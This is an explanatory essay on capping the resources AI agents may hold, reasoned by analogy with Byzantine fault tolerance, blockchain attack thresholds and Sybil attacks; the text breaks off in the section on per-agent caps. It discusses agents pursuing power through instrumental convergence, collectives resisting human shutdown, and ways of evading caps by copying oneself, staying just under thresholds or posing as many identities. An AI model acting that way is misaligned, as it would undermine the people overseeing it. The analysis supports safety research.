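# Limits on resource concentration as a safety mechanism for AI agents

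## The proposal to cap what AI agents can hold

Several researchers have proposed capping the resources that any one AI agent can hold, such as computing power ("compute"), money or voting influence. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code, making payments or starting other agents. The cap can be a fixed amount or a fixed share of the total. Stricter versions also apply it to groups of agents and to the people and firms who run them. One argument for a cap is the old political idea that power does less damage in bad hands when it is dispersed. Another comes from computer science. Engineers can prove that certain computer networks keep working correctly as long as no attacker controls more than a set share of some resource, whoever the attacker is and whatever the attacker wants. If a similar guarantee held for AI agents, society could tolerate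 some agents with harmful goals, because none of them could gain enough resources to do serious damage.

### What agents gather, and why

Most current agents consist of a language model inside a larger program. In Tarsney's description (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, 2025), a user gives an objective in ordinary language, the model develops a plan, and the surrounding program carries out the plan and feeds the results back. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, defines an agent more broadly as any process that uses observations, internal states, computation and resources to choose actions in pursuit of goals. This definition includes humans.

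*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for agents, points out that an agent needs compute to run and that cutting off its compute ends it. Money is another resource agents could hold. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes markets in which agents have budgets and pay one another. In one example, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for a payment from the other, then spends the money on a request its user cares about more. The paper also suggests that agents' currencies could be exchangeable for compute, so an agent that holds little compute now could still have the money to buy a lot more later.

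Credentials, the keys, certificates and permissions that let an agent into a system, are also a resource. Chaffer (2025), in *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, imagines a trading agent that gets live stock-exchange data by pledging a token that certifies its compliance with market rules. Finally, an agent can gather more agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper from Google DeepMind, note that agents may be copied or may create proxies and sub-agents. Unlike a person, an agent can split in two and claim a second allowance, unless the rule counts the copies together.

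Some agents will accumulate resources because they were told to, such as an agent whose task is to earn money. The more ambitious claim is that agents with almost any goal have a reason to gather resources. This is an example of what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals help with nearly every final goal and so can be predicted without knowing an agent's final goal. Its best-known advocates are Steve Omohundro (in 2008) and Nick Bostrom (in 2012). The claim does not require that an agent "wants" anything in a deep sense. According to *How to Count AIs*, the agent only needs to be able to recognise that it will not achieve its goals without resources.

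Tarsney gives the claim a mathematical form. He models an agent moving through a tree of choices and chance events towards a final outcome. From each point in the tree, the agent can reach a set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, and a larger set means more power. He assumes complete ignorance about the agent's values, so its utilities come from a random draw that favours no outcome over any other. If all the lotteries on one branch lie strictly inside the set on another, then every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes takes the branch with the larger set. Money, energy and compute enlarge the set insofar as they help with every goal. Tarsney admits that this step is "a bit more tenuous", since few real resources are that general.

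The main doubt is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two branches. On the first, it can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. On the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to a quarter, leaving each of the rest at one twelfth. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless takes the first branch, because it is then certain of a perfect outcome instead of having eleven chances in twelve. An agent that finds one outcome perfect and nine worthless takes the second, which gives it a chance of a quarter instead of a ninth, so neither branch simply has more power. Gallow, whose 2024 paper Tarsney discusses, goes further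 and does not count power among the convergent goals.

The argument regains much of its force for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what agents will do in a world of many comparable powers, where no one can hope for near-absolute power and seeking it is dangerous. This is a weak objection to caps, because a cap that worked would keep agents in such a world, and so might reduce their motive to seek power as well as their ability to gain it.

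### The proposals

The broadest version of the proposal is in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *resilience via fragmented power*, which argues that even a malevolent AI "is not a problem if its power is small". A society of AIs would then have to stop any member or group that amassed too much power. The post doesn't specify a limit and calls its own list of strategies "not very actionable".

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes far more mechanisms. It starts from the possibility that general intelligence, the ability to do any task that humans routinely do, first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. Tomašev and colleagues call this patchwork AGI. For example, one agent searches for market news, another extracts figures from company filings, a third runs the analysis, and a fourth hands out the work and assembles the report. Limits on individual agents would miss such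 a collective, so the paper's "anti-agent-monopoly measures" cover any "single agent, agent orchestrator, agent-holding entity or agent collective" that gathers outsized power and compute inside a controlled market. The measures include taxes on excessive accumulation, extra inspection for entities that seek power, and quotas that switch on when monitoring detects trouble, such as one party monopolising compute, an agent producing new agents quickly, or a sudden jump in success on benchmark tasks. The response could be to quarantine the agents concerned and strictly limit their resources.

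The DeepMind proposal gives no number for the cap, partly by design. It predicts that advanced agents will adjust their behaviour to stay just below any fixed threshold, so it recommends that the triggers for intervention change over time and stay hidden from participants. This is sensible enforcement, but it departs from the computer networks behind the analogy, where the threshold is public and anyone can check what it guarantees.

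Hyland and colleagues argue for "bounded multi-agent systems", in which many specialised agents together do the work of one general system, and designers limit each agent's abilities, permissions and resource budget from the start. A limit might be a fixed allowance of compute for reasoning or a ban on outside communication. The aim is to stop any one agent from gaining enough capability, information and power to control the others. The agent most likely to gain this control is the orchestrator, which assigns work to the rest. They accept that an unrestricted orchestrator would bring back the concentration they want to avoid, so they would give it a narrow mandate or use several orchestrators that check one another.

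These budgets are amounts suited to a task, not shares of a total. The body of the paper gives no figure for any of them, and it could hardly do so, because the authors say that existing theories do not tell designers which resource limits would produce which set of abilities. They list collusion and Sybil attacks, in which one controller poses as many participants, among the problems that their approach inherits from human institutions. (A controller is the person, firm or AI system whose decisions direct one or more agents or accounts.)

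Chaffer's proposed cap would limit voting power. His "AgentBound Tokens" are digital certificates that identify an agent, record its conduct and serve as a deposit, part of which the agent loses if it misbehaves. The tokens an agent stakes also give it weight in governing the system, alongside a score for useful work. To keep rich participants from taking over, Chaffer suggests that "per-agent caps" could limit the tokens that "any single entity" can stake. The two quoted phrases describe different rules. A per-agent cap limits each agent separately, while a per-controller cap limits the total across all the agents that one controller directs. Only the second would stop a rich participant who runs a hundred agents. Chaffer gives no figure for the cap and describes the framework as purely theoretical.

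A number does appear in one proposal. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, design an economy in which agents with different owners bid for the tasks that make up a larger mission. A supervising agent approves the assignment of tasks only if it reaches a minimum "fairness score", by default 600 out of 1,000. The score rests on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration that adds up the squares of the participants' shares. With *p* producers and an index of *H*, the score is

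1000 × (1 − (*H* − 1/*p*) / (1 − 1/*p*)),

so an even split scores 1,000 and a monopoly scores 0. If one producer takes a share *s* and the others divide the rest evenly, a minimum of 600 works out to

*s* ≤ 1/*p* + √0.4 × (1 − 1/*p*).

With two producers the largest share is about 82 percent, and it falls towards 63 percent as the pool grows.

This is a loose limit. It applies to the tasks in one mission, not to money or compute that an agent has saved up, and it allows one producer to take a clear majority of those tasks. It also counts agents rather than owners, even though AgentCity ties every agent to a human owner. Three agents with the same owner could divide all the tasks equally among themselves and still stay within the limit.

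Two related proposals would cap features of the AI system itself rather than its holdings. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests legal limits, modelled on emission standards, on how much agency developers may build into a system. Keep the Future Human, a website arguing for limits on advanced AI, proposes a hard cap on the computation that goes into a neural network. An inspector could in principle check either limit by examining one system, but a cap on an agent's share of resources is harder to check because the share depends on what everyone else has.

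### Consensus, blockchains and stake

The idea of a safe share comes from distributed systems, groups of computers (nodes) that do one job together by exchanging messages. The nodes reach consensus when they settle on the same result even though some of them may be broken or hostile. The worst kind of failure is a Byzantine fault, in which a node may behave in any way at all, including telling different nodes different things. A good consensus method provides consistency, so that honest nodes never accept conflicting results, and liveness, so that the system keeps producing results. (Computer scientists call the first property "safety", which invites confusion with AI safety.)

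deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, apply the scheme to AI directly. They would run several AI models side by side on the same input and act only on an answer that enough of them support. A self-driving car, for instance, would brake or continue according to the agreement of several perception and planning modules, and four modules could tolerate one that fails in an arbitrary way. In this design each module has one vote, which works because a single engineer decides which modules to install.

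A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in common. It consists of blocks, each carrying a digital fingerprint of the one before, so a change to an old entry breaks every later link. Anyone can take part in a large public blockchain under as many names as they like. If each name counted equally, whoever invented the most names could control the record, so blockchains instead weight participants by a scarce resource. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error. A miner's chance of adding the next block is proportional to its share of the computing work. Ethereum uses proof of stake, in which participants lock up money as a deposit, or stake, and their weight is proportional to the deposit.

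In a proof-of-stake network, a validator is an identity that votes on new blocks, and one controller may run many validators. Many owners delegate their mining power or stake, which means they keep ownership but let a pool or an operator use it. Counting owners can therefore make control look widely spread when a few operators make the decisions.

### The argument in four premises

Carrying the blockchain guarantee over to AI agents takes four premises:

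1. There is a threshold, a share of some resource below which an attacker cannot break a stated guarantee.
2. Someone can count shares by controller, adding together everything that one controller directs.
3. Each controller's holdings stay below the threshold over time.
4. Controllers below the threshold act independently, so that they never add up to one attacker above it.

If all four hold, no attacker can break the guarantee. The proofs about consensus establish only the first, and only for their own systems, where the threshold is usually one third or one half. They assume that an attacker's share stays below that threshold, but whether it does depends on markets and institutions.

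None of the proposals for AI agents proves even the first premise. A blockchain has an exact guarantee, such as no conflicting records, and a precise description of the attack. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev and colleagues, describes the danger as a collective of agents that outcompetes the rest of the market and uses its resources to resist human attempts to stop it. It is far from clear what share of which resource would make that possible.

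Fernandez (2026), in *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, shows why the second premise matters. If a system gives each of its *N* agents the same allowance of actions, a controller with *m* agents gets *m*/*N* of the total. Someone who registers 40 of the 100 agents in a pool therefore gets 40 percent, without any agent breaking a rule. A quota that divides capacity equally among *M* controllers limits each of them to 1/*M*, however many agents they register. But this quota requires a record of who controls each agent, which Fernandez's model assumes is available. The DeepMind proposal would create that record by requiring the owner of every agent, including agents created by other agents, to prove a legal identity before the agent may enter the market.

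The third premise is about growth. A controller who starts with 5 percent of a market, and whose holdings grow 10 percent a month relative to everyone else's, passes one third after about two years without making any suspicious transactions. Someone therefore has to keep measuring shares after agents join, and has to be able to take resources away from, or refuse them to, a participant who has grown without doing anything wrong.

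Independence, the fourth premise, may be the hardest to secure for AI. Ruan and Zhang assume that most owners in their economy are reasonable, a standard assumption in the design of such systems. deVadoss and Artzt warn that identical copies of a model could all fail in the same way, and they recommend using models with different designs and training data. Agents in a real market may lack this variety, since many of them could be instances of one base model even if they have different owners. The relevant measure is then the effective share, which is the combined share of all the holders that would act together. Ten firms that each hold 9 percent of a market's compute would all satisfy a 10 percent cap. But if all ten run the same model, and a flaw leads that model to act against its users, the effective share is 90 percent.

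## Where the one-third and one-half thresholds come from

The existence of a threshold is by far the best supported of the four premises, because computer scientists have proved it for many systems, though the threshold varies between them. One third comes from counting votes within a known group of computers, while Bitcoin's one half comes from a race between miners. Both figures depend on assumptions about the network and the attacker, and changing those assumptions can change the threshold substantially.

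### Overlapping quorums

Suppose a bank keeps copies of its ledger on 100 computers, and up to 33 of them may suffer Byzantine faults. The honest computers must record the same payments in the same order, so they vote on each entry. How many votes should make an entry final?

The bank cannot require more than 67 votes, because the faulty computers could then halt the ledger by failing to vote. Suppose it requires exactly 67, so that any 67 computers form a quorum, a group large enough to make a binding decision. Now suppose that two conflicting entries, which pay the same deposit to two different people, both get 67 votes. That makes 134 votes, but the bank has only 100 computers, so at least 34 computers must have voted for both entries. At most 33 of those are faulty, so at least one is honest. Honest computers never vote for two conflicting entries, so the two entries cannot both become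 final.

*Odontoceti* (2025), a paper on a fast consensus method, reaches the same contradiction by counting computers. Each of the two quorums would need at least 34 honest members, and no honest computer could belong to both. With the 33 faulty computers, the 68 or more honest ones would add up to at least 101 in a group of 100.

The general rule follows from two requirements, which *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) calls quorum availability and quorum intersection. Let there be *n* nodes, of which up to *f* are faulty, and let a quorum have *q* members. Availability means that the honest nodes can form a quorum by themselves, so *q* ≤ *n* − *f*. Intersection means that any two quorums share an honest node. Two quorums share at least 2*q* − *n* nodes, so this number must be greater than *f*. With the largest quorum that availability allows, the condition becomes

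2(*n* − *f*) − *n* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

The smallest group that tolerates *f* faults therefore has *n* = 3*f* + 1 nodes. In deVadoss and Artzt's example, which has four driving modules, *f* = 1. If 34 of the bank's 100 computers were faulty, a quorum could have at most 66 members, and two such quorums might share only 32 computers, all of them faulty.

Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explains that the honest computers cannot rely on waiting for every honest vote on a network like the internet, where messages can take any amount of time. A faulty computer that doesn't answer looks the same as an honest one with a slow connection. The 33 silent computers might all be honest, and the 67 that voted might include every faulty one. Even then, 34 honest computers have the entry, and the next quorum of 67 must include at least one of them, so the group's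 decision is never lost.

Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, turned this reasoning into a working system. One computer acts as leader and gives each request a number. A faulty leader could give the same number to two different requests, so the computers tell one another what they received and proceed only when 67 reports match. They then exchange votes, and each computer carries out the request once it has 67 votes. A customer accepts an answer after 34 computers have sent the same one, since at least one of the 34 must be honest. If the leader stalls, the others replace it. Liskov summarizes the principle as "we can trust the group but not the individuals". A file service that Castro and Liskov built this way ran only 3 percent slower than a standard one without copies.

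### What signatures and timing change

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proves the one-third limit using generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. In the smallest case, a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three men is a traitor. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack", but Lieutenant 2 tells him the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 cannot find out which. He has to obey the order he received, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a Lieutenant 2 who received "retreat" has to retreat. No procedure can therefore prevent a traitorous commander from making two loyal lieutenants take opposite actions.

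The same limit applies to larger groups. If some procedure let 99 generals cope with 33 traitors, three generals could use it to cope with one traitor by each acting out the parts of 33 generals, but the three-general case has no solution. Four generals can cope with one traitor. The three lieutenants tell one another what order they heard and follow the majority, so a single traitor cannot make the loyal lieutenants disagree.

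All this assumes what Lamport and colleagues call oral messages, which carry no proof of what an earlier sender said. With unforgeable signatures, the two lieutenants can show each other their signed orders, see the commander's signature on both "attack" and "retreat", and conclude that he is the traitor. Lamport and colleagues prove that signatures let the loyal generals agree on an order no matter how many traitors there are.

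Dolev and Strong (1982) made the signed version efficient in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, introduces their method through a simpler one that fails. The leader signs a value and sends it out in round one, and in round two everyone forwards what they received. A faulty leader can defeat this by staying silent in round one and sending the value to only a few nodes in round two, too late for them to tell the others. Dolev and Strong prevent this by having a node accept a value in round *k* only if *k* different nodes have signed it, starting with the leader. If up to *t* nodes may be faulty, the method runs for *t* + 1 rounds, so a value that arrives in the last round carries *t* + 1 signatures. At least one signer is therefore honest, and that node sent the value to everybody when it signed. All honest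 nodes thus end up with the same values. If there is exactly one, they choose it, and otherwise they use a default.

This method has no one-third limit. It works even if 98 of 100 nodes are faulty, although it then takes 99 rounds, and Dolev and Strong prove that no method can guarantee agreement in fewer. Every node must know when each round ends, because an honest message that arrived late would have too few signatures and be rejected. As Decentralized Thoughts points out, a node also cannot prove to an outsider when it received a message, so once half the nodes are faulty, the method stops working for passive or offline users who want to consult the result.

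The one-half threshold can come from combining signatures with an assumption about how long messages take. *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (Abraham, Devadas and colleagues, 2017) does this to keep a shared record with *n* = 2*f* + 1 nodes, of which *f* can be faulty. Liskov's work before 1999 reached the same threshold by assuming that faulty computers crash but never lie. Any two simple majorities share at least one member, and because that member never lies, it is enough to keep the record consistent.

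| How faulty nodes behave | Signatures | Message delays | Nodes needed for *f* faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| They crash but never lie | Not needed | Unknown | 2*f* + 1 |
| They may do anything | No | Within a known limit | 3*f* + 1 |
| They may do anything | Yes | Unknown | 3*f* + 1 |
| They may do anything | Yes | Within a known limit | 2*f* + 1 for a record that outsiders consult; any number above *f* for agreement among the nodes themselves |

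*Granular Synchrony* (2024) studies an intermediate case, in which only some of a network's connections are dependable. It finds that group sizes between 2*f* + 1 and 3*f* + 1 can be enough if the dependable connections are in the right places.

Castro and Liskov argue against relying on known delays in systems that face deliberate attack, even though known delays allow a higher tolerance. An attacker can slow down honest computers until the others take them for faulty and expel them, which is usually easier than breaking into them. A system designed to tolerate 49 faulty computers may then lose its guarantee to an attacker who controls far fewer.

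### The proof-of-work race

Quorums need a list of members. Bitcoin has no such list because anyone can start mining without telling anybody. Nobody therefore knows how many miners make up two thirds. Bitcoin's nodes instead accept whichever valid chain of blocks contains the most work.

The main attack on this rule is the double spend. An attacker pays a merchant and secretly builds another branch of the chain that sends the same coins elsewhere. The merchant hands over the goods once the network has added *z* blocks, starting with the one that contains the payment. If the secret branch ever overtakes the public one, the attacker publishes it, every node switches to it, and the merchant loses the payment.

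Nakamoto, in *Bitcoin* (2008), the paper that introduced the currency, treats the race as a gambling problem. Let *p* be the probability that honest miners find the next block and *q* = 1 − *p* the probability that the attacker does. Write *a* for the attacker's chance of ever making up a deficit of one block. With probability *q* the attacker makes it up at once. With probability *p* the deficit grows to two, and the attacker must then make up one block twice. So

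*a* = *q* + *pa*²,

which has the solutions *a* = 1 and *a* = *q*/*p*. If the attacker is weaker than the honest miners, the answer is *q*/*p*, and a deficit of *z* blocks means winning this gamble *z* times. Nakamoto's formula for the chance of ever catching up is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*z* when *p* > *q*, and 1 when *p* ≤ *q*.

For an attacker with 30 percent of the computing power, (*q*/*p*)^5 is about 1.4 percent. The merchant's real risk after five blocks is much higher, because the attacker has been mining too while the merchant waited, and will typically have found about two blocks. Nakamoto's table takes this head start into account:

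| Blocks the merchant waits for | Chance that a 30 percent attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 17.7% |
| 10 | 4.2% |
| 20 | 0.25% |
| 30 | 0.015% |
| 50 | 0.00006% |

In Nakamoto's model, waiting for five blocks brings the risk of a reversed payment below 0.1 percent if the attacker has 10 percent of the computing power. Ozisik and Levine (2017) rebuilt the derivation, tested it by simulation, and found that one imperfect component makes the model slightly too optimistic. To keep the risk from a 30 percent attacker below 0.1 percent, a merchant should wait for 32 blocks instead of Nakamoto's 24.

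The guarantee ends at one half, because an attacker with as much computing power as everyone else combined will eventually catch up from any deficit, however long the merchant waits. The wait needed for security becomes long well before that point. By Nakamoto's figures, a merchant who wants the same 0.1 percent risk against an attacker with 45 percent of the computing power must wait for 340 blocks, more than two days at Bitcoin's usual pace of one block every ten minutes. A final entry in the bank's ledger stays final as long as no more than 33 computers are faulty. Aliyu, Kannengießer and Sunyaev (2025), in *From Concept to Measurement*, call this deterministic finality and contrast it with Bitcoin's probabilistic finality, in which the chance of reversal shrinks with every block but never reaches zero.

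### Selfish mining

Ittay Eyal and Emin Gün Sirer showed in *Majority Is Not Enough* (2014) that miners with less than half the power can gain by not mining honestly, which Nakamoto's calculation had assumed they could not. A miner who finds a block normally announces it at once to collect the reward. A "selfish" pool instead keeps the block secret and starts on the next one, while other miners are still trying to extend the chain from the previous block.

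What happens next depends on luck. If the pool is two blocks ahead when the other miners find one, it publishes both of its blocks, and the others' block becomes worthless. If the pool is only one ahead, it publishes immediately and the network has to choose between two rival blocks of equal standing. The outcome of such ties depends on γ, the share of the other miners' computing power that goes to work on the pool's block. The strategy costs the pool some blocks as well, but above a certain size it costs everyone else more. Selfish mining beats honest mining when the pool's share of the computing power exceeds

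(1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ).

If the pool loses every tie (γ = 0), the limit is one third. In this model, a pool with 40 percent of the power would then still earn about 48 percent of the rewards. If the other miners split evenly (γ = 1/2), the limit is one quarter, and a pool connected well enough to win every tie would profit at any size.

Selfish mining has its own one-third threshold, which is unrelated to the one-third figure for quorums, although the two often appear side by side. *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (Kwon, Liu and colleagues, 2019) lists selfish mining above 33 percent, double spending above 50 percent, and the stalling of systems like Castro and Liskov's above 33 percent. Selfish mining takes income from honest miners. It does not let a pool rewrite old payments at will, but it can lead to that, because once a pool pays better than honest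 mining, other miners have a reason to join it and it may grow towards a majority. A cap just under one half would not remove this incentive to concentrate, which begins much lower.

### What a share of Ethereum's stake can do

Ethereum applies the quorum rule to money instead of computers. A block becomes final when validators with two thirds of the total stake have voted for it. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense*, a guide on the project's website, sets out what an attacker gains at each level:

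| Share of the stake | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
| One third | Stop blocks from becoming final by not voting; with slightly more, and with enough control over message timing, make two conflicting chains final |
| More than one half | Decide which chain the honest validators follow, leave out chosen transactions and reorder recent blocks |
| Two thirds | Make any valid chain final without help, and replace blocks that were already final |

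An attacker cannot create new coins or empty other people's accounts, however much of the stake they control, because every node checks each transaction for a valid signature and a sufficient balance.

The attack on finality with just over one third of the stake works the same way as the bank example. An attacker with 34 percent votes for two competing chains and arranges for half of the honest validators to see one chain first and the other half to see the other first. Each chain then has 34 + 33 = 67 percent of the stake behind it, and both become final. The guide gives no automatic way to resolve this. The people who run and use Ethereum would have to agree on which chain to keep.

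If an attacker refuses to vote, the protocol starts an inactivity leak, which gradually drains the deposits of non-voting validators until the voting ones again hold two thirds of the stake. For example, if an attacker with 40 percent of the stake stops voting, the leak has to drain about a quarter of the attacker's deposits before the honest 60 percent can make blocks final.

Voting for two chains brings a much heavier penalty. Validators sign their votes, so anyone who sees both votes has proof of the offence, and the protocol can destroy the deposits behind them, which is called slashing. The penalty grows with the number of validators that offend at the same time, and an attacker who makes two chains final with 34 percent of the stake loses all of it. An attacker on Bitcoin pays for machines and electricity but keeps the machines, which makes a second attempt cheaper. On Ethereum, the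 attacker would have to buy a new stake and then wait in a queue for new validators. According to the guide, adding enough validators to double the total stake takes about 200 days.

Slashing punishes validators that sign contradictory votes, but a majority can leave out certain people's transactions without contradicting itself. According to the guide, the defence against such a majority is the community, which could move to a chain without the attacker's validators and leave the attacker holding coins that nobody wants. This would be hard to organise, since some honest users would lose money in the switch and others who had profited on the attacker's chain might oppose it.

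An attacker with less stake than these thresholds can also do harm. One attack that displaces an honest block first appeared to need 30 percent of the stake, then 2 percent, and then a single validator. In *Three Attacks on Proof-of-Stake Ethereum*, Schwarz-Schilling, Neu and colleagues described one that needs only a vanishingly small fraction. These attacks depend on very precise control over when messages arrive, and Ethereum's developers have since prevented the known ones or made them much harder. In *Max Attestation Matters*, Zhang, Li and Duan described an attack that makes honest validators lose money to inactivity penalties even though they follow every rule. In a moderate-size system, an attacker with 29.6 percent of the stake could keep this up continuously. The quorum theorem still holds, because it rules out only conflicting final blocks and not other harms in the same system,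 such as lost income.

### The price of a majority

Eric Budish, an economist at the University of Chicago, asked what it costs to keep a majority out of an attacker's reach. His argument in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018) starts from the fact that anyone may mine. As long as mining is profitable, more miners join, until their total spending per block is roughly equal to the reward per block, *R*. An outsider who wants to outpace them for *t* blocks has to spend at least as much as they do, or about *tR*. (The true cost is lower if the attacker also collects the rewards on the winning chain.) An attack that would bring in *V* is therefore unprofitable only if

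*R* > *V*/*t*.

An attacker wins the prize *V* once, but the network has to pay the reward *R* for every block, whether or not anyone attacks. If an attack takes ten blocks and could win $100 million, the reward must be at least $10 million per block, or about $1.4 billion a day at Bitcoin's pace. Protecting against a prize ten times larger costs ten times as much. With most other kinds of security, a small increase in spending can buy much more protection. For example, a slightly longer encryption key takes almost no extra computation and can make the encryption vastly harder to break.

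Budish recognises one case in which an attack would be far more expensive. If the attacker needs specialised machines that are useless for anything else, and the attack destroys the currency's value, the machines become worthless too. But this protection relies on the threat that the whole system would collapse. It also fails for smaller currencies whose mining equipment has other uses, and several of these have suffered majority attacks.

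Slashing is a better solution because it destroys only the attacker's capital. Budish, Andrew Lewis-Pye and Tim Roughgarden later proved that a proof-of-stake system can do this to any attacker with less than two thirds of the stake, if messages arrive within a known time and honest validators stay active. Without a known limit on message delays, no system can do it once the attacker holds a third of the stake.

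Unlike the proofs about quorums, these economic arguments depend on the attacker's motives. The bank's ledger stays consistent whatever the 33 faulty computers do, but a high price deters only attackers who care about the price, and only if *V* covers everything they stand to gain, including gains made outside the blockchain. Someone who has bet on a fall in the currency could profit from an attack that loses money on the blockchain. An AI agent with an unusual goal might accept a loss that no investor would, so a cap on AI agents that worked by making concentration expensive would offer weaker protection than the analogy with Byzantine faults suggests.

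### What the proofs assume and guarantee

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the security proofs for Bitcoin and the main proof-of-stake designs all assume a limit on the attacker's share of the total resource. The rest must belong to honest participants, which in this literature means participants who follow the protocol's rules.

Castro and Liskov assume that computers fail independently, and they say that under attack this holds only if someone arranges it. Each computer should run a different version of the software on a different operating system, with its own password and its own administrator. Validators that all ran the same AI model would violate this assumption. Validators must also earn more from honest work than from colluding. In a model by Michelle Yeo and a colleague, validators can join a coalition that ignores everyone else's blocks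 and shares out the extra rewards. Anyone who stays out risks exclusion, so the best choice for each validator is to join. *A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026) finds a partial remedy. When a large coalition risks detection and a fall in the currency's price, validators with big stakes can expect to earn less from some coalitions than from honest work, and small validators have trouble reaching the necessary share without them. In both models, no single validator needs to hold a share near the threshold.

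Network delays affect each design differently. Castro and Liskov's ledger stays consistent however slow the network is, but makes progress only if delays do not keep growing indefinitely. This condition was unavoidable, because earlier work had proved that no method can guarantee consensus when messages may take forever. In Bitcoin, slow connections lead honest miners to build on different blocks and waste part of their work. Aliyu and colleagues note that this makes double spending and selfish mining easier.

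The proofs also assume that the attacker cannot forge an honest participant's signature. Castro and Liskov state this as a limit on the attacker's computing ability, and write only that the techniques they use "are thought to have these properties". In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026), the companies announced that while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public.

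If all the assumptions hold, the system has consistency and liveness, but its records may still be false and its requests harmful. Lamport and colleagues warn that a faulty radar may supply meaningless readings, and that their method ensures only that every processor uses the same meaningless reading. Castro and Liskov add that a malicious user with the right permissions can fill a shared file with garbage, which all the honest computers will store. They also note that a single faulty computer can leak everything it holds.

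A cap on AI agents needs a different kind of guarantee from the one these theorems provide. Lamport and colleagues began with two requirements, that the loyal generals all follow the same plan and that a few traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one. They did not try to formalise the second, which they found hard because it would mean "saying precisely what a bad plan is". Their theorems instead use a narrower condition, that a loyal general's message reaches every other loyal general unchanged. An AI agent with 5 percent of a ledger's votes cannot make the ledger inconsistent, but no theorem limits what the agent can buy with the money in its account.

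## How one controller passes as many

The thresholds of one third and one half apply to everything an attacker controls, no matter how many names the attacker uses. But only the names are visible in a network, so for a resource cap to work like a threshold, someone has to find out which names belong to the same controller. This is very hard in a system that anyone can join.

### Identities without an authority

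The standard account of the problem is *The Sybil Attack* (2002), by John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft. He had in mind systems that keep copies of a file on several strangers' computers, so that no single stranger can destroy it. The precaution fails if one person is posing as all the strangers.

In Douceur's model, controllers (he calls them entities) exchange messages over a shared network. Each presents one or more identities, which are names that persist from one message to the next, such as the fingerprint of a cryptographic key. Correct controllers follow the rules and present one identity each. Faulty ones can do anything their resources permit, including inventing more identities. The model favors the defenders by assuming that every message arrives within a known time, nobody can jam the network, and nobody can break the cryptography. Douceur leaves out direct physical links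 because a cable to a particular machine would already identify it.

Someone who meets a new identity can ask a trusted agency about it, test it directly, or rely on other identities to vouch for it. An agency prevents one controller from passing as many if it reliably certifies only one identity per controller. Some systems depend on such an agency without acknowledging it. Douceur's example is a storage system that named each computer partly by its internet address, and so relied on ICANN, the body that oversees the allocation of addresses. A proposed privacy feature for internet addresses would have removed much of this protection without any change to the storage system.

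Without an agency, a tester can directly prove that two identities have different controllers only by setting a task that one controller could not do alone. The tester could demand replies within a short time, ask each identity to store a large amount of unique data, or set each one a computing puzzle. These tests all measure resources, so an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ten participants. A harder test would exclude the weakest participant. The gap in resources is often far larger than tenfold. Kwon and colleagues looked up the computing speeds of users in Slush, a Bitcoin mining pool, and found some below 3.1 billion guesses a second and others above 404 million billion. A puzzle that the slowest user could solve in time would let the fastest pose as more than 130 million participants.

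The tests must also take place at the same time. An attacker who takes them one after another can use the same machine every time to pass as any number of participants. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for random pieces of the data and expel any identity that fails to produce them. But the data has to fill most of each participant's disk, which leaves little room for the work the system is supposed to do.

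Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose a newcomer needs ten existing members to vouch for it. Ten faulty members can then vouch for an unlimited number of invented identities, and so can a single attacker with enough resources to pose as ten members. Even an attacker with the weakest machine gains if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can divide them into 100 groups of ten and take each group's test under a different name. Ten members then vouch for each name, which gives the attacker 100 identities.

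A few faulty computers can exceed a fault threshold by posing as many. Suppose a group of 100 computers works correctly as long as fewer than a third of its members are faulty. If five are faulty and each poses as ten, the group appears to have 145 members, of which 50 are faulty, more than a third.

Douceur concludes that resource tests work only if all participants have nearly equal resources and everyone tests all identities simultaneously. If members also accept newcomers whom others vouch for, the number vouching for each newcomer must exceed the number of faulty participants in the whole system. He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network. A market that contains both a hobbyist's assistant and a technology company's fleet of agents would not meet the condition of nearly equal resources.

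### Why a cap on each agent fails

Bitcoin avoids the problem because a miner's influence depends on computing power. A miner with 10 percent of the computing power finds about 10 percent of the blocks, whether it uses one name or a thousand. Maleki and colleagues call this property additivity, meaning that a controller's influence depends on its total resources and not on how it divides them among identities. Stake has the same property, so security proofs can set a limit on the attacker's total share without anyone knowing how many names the attacker uses.

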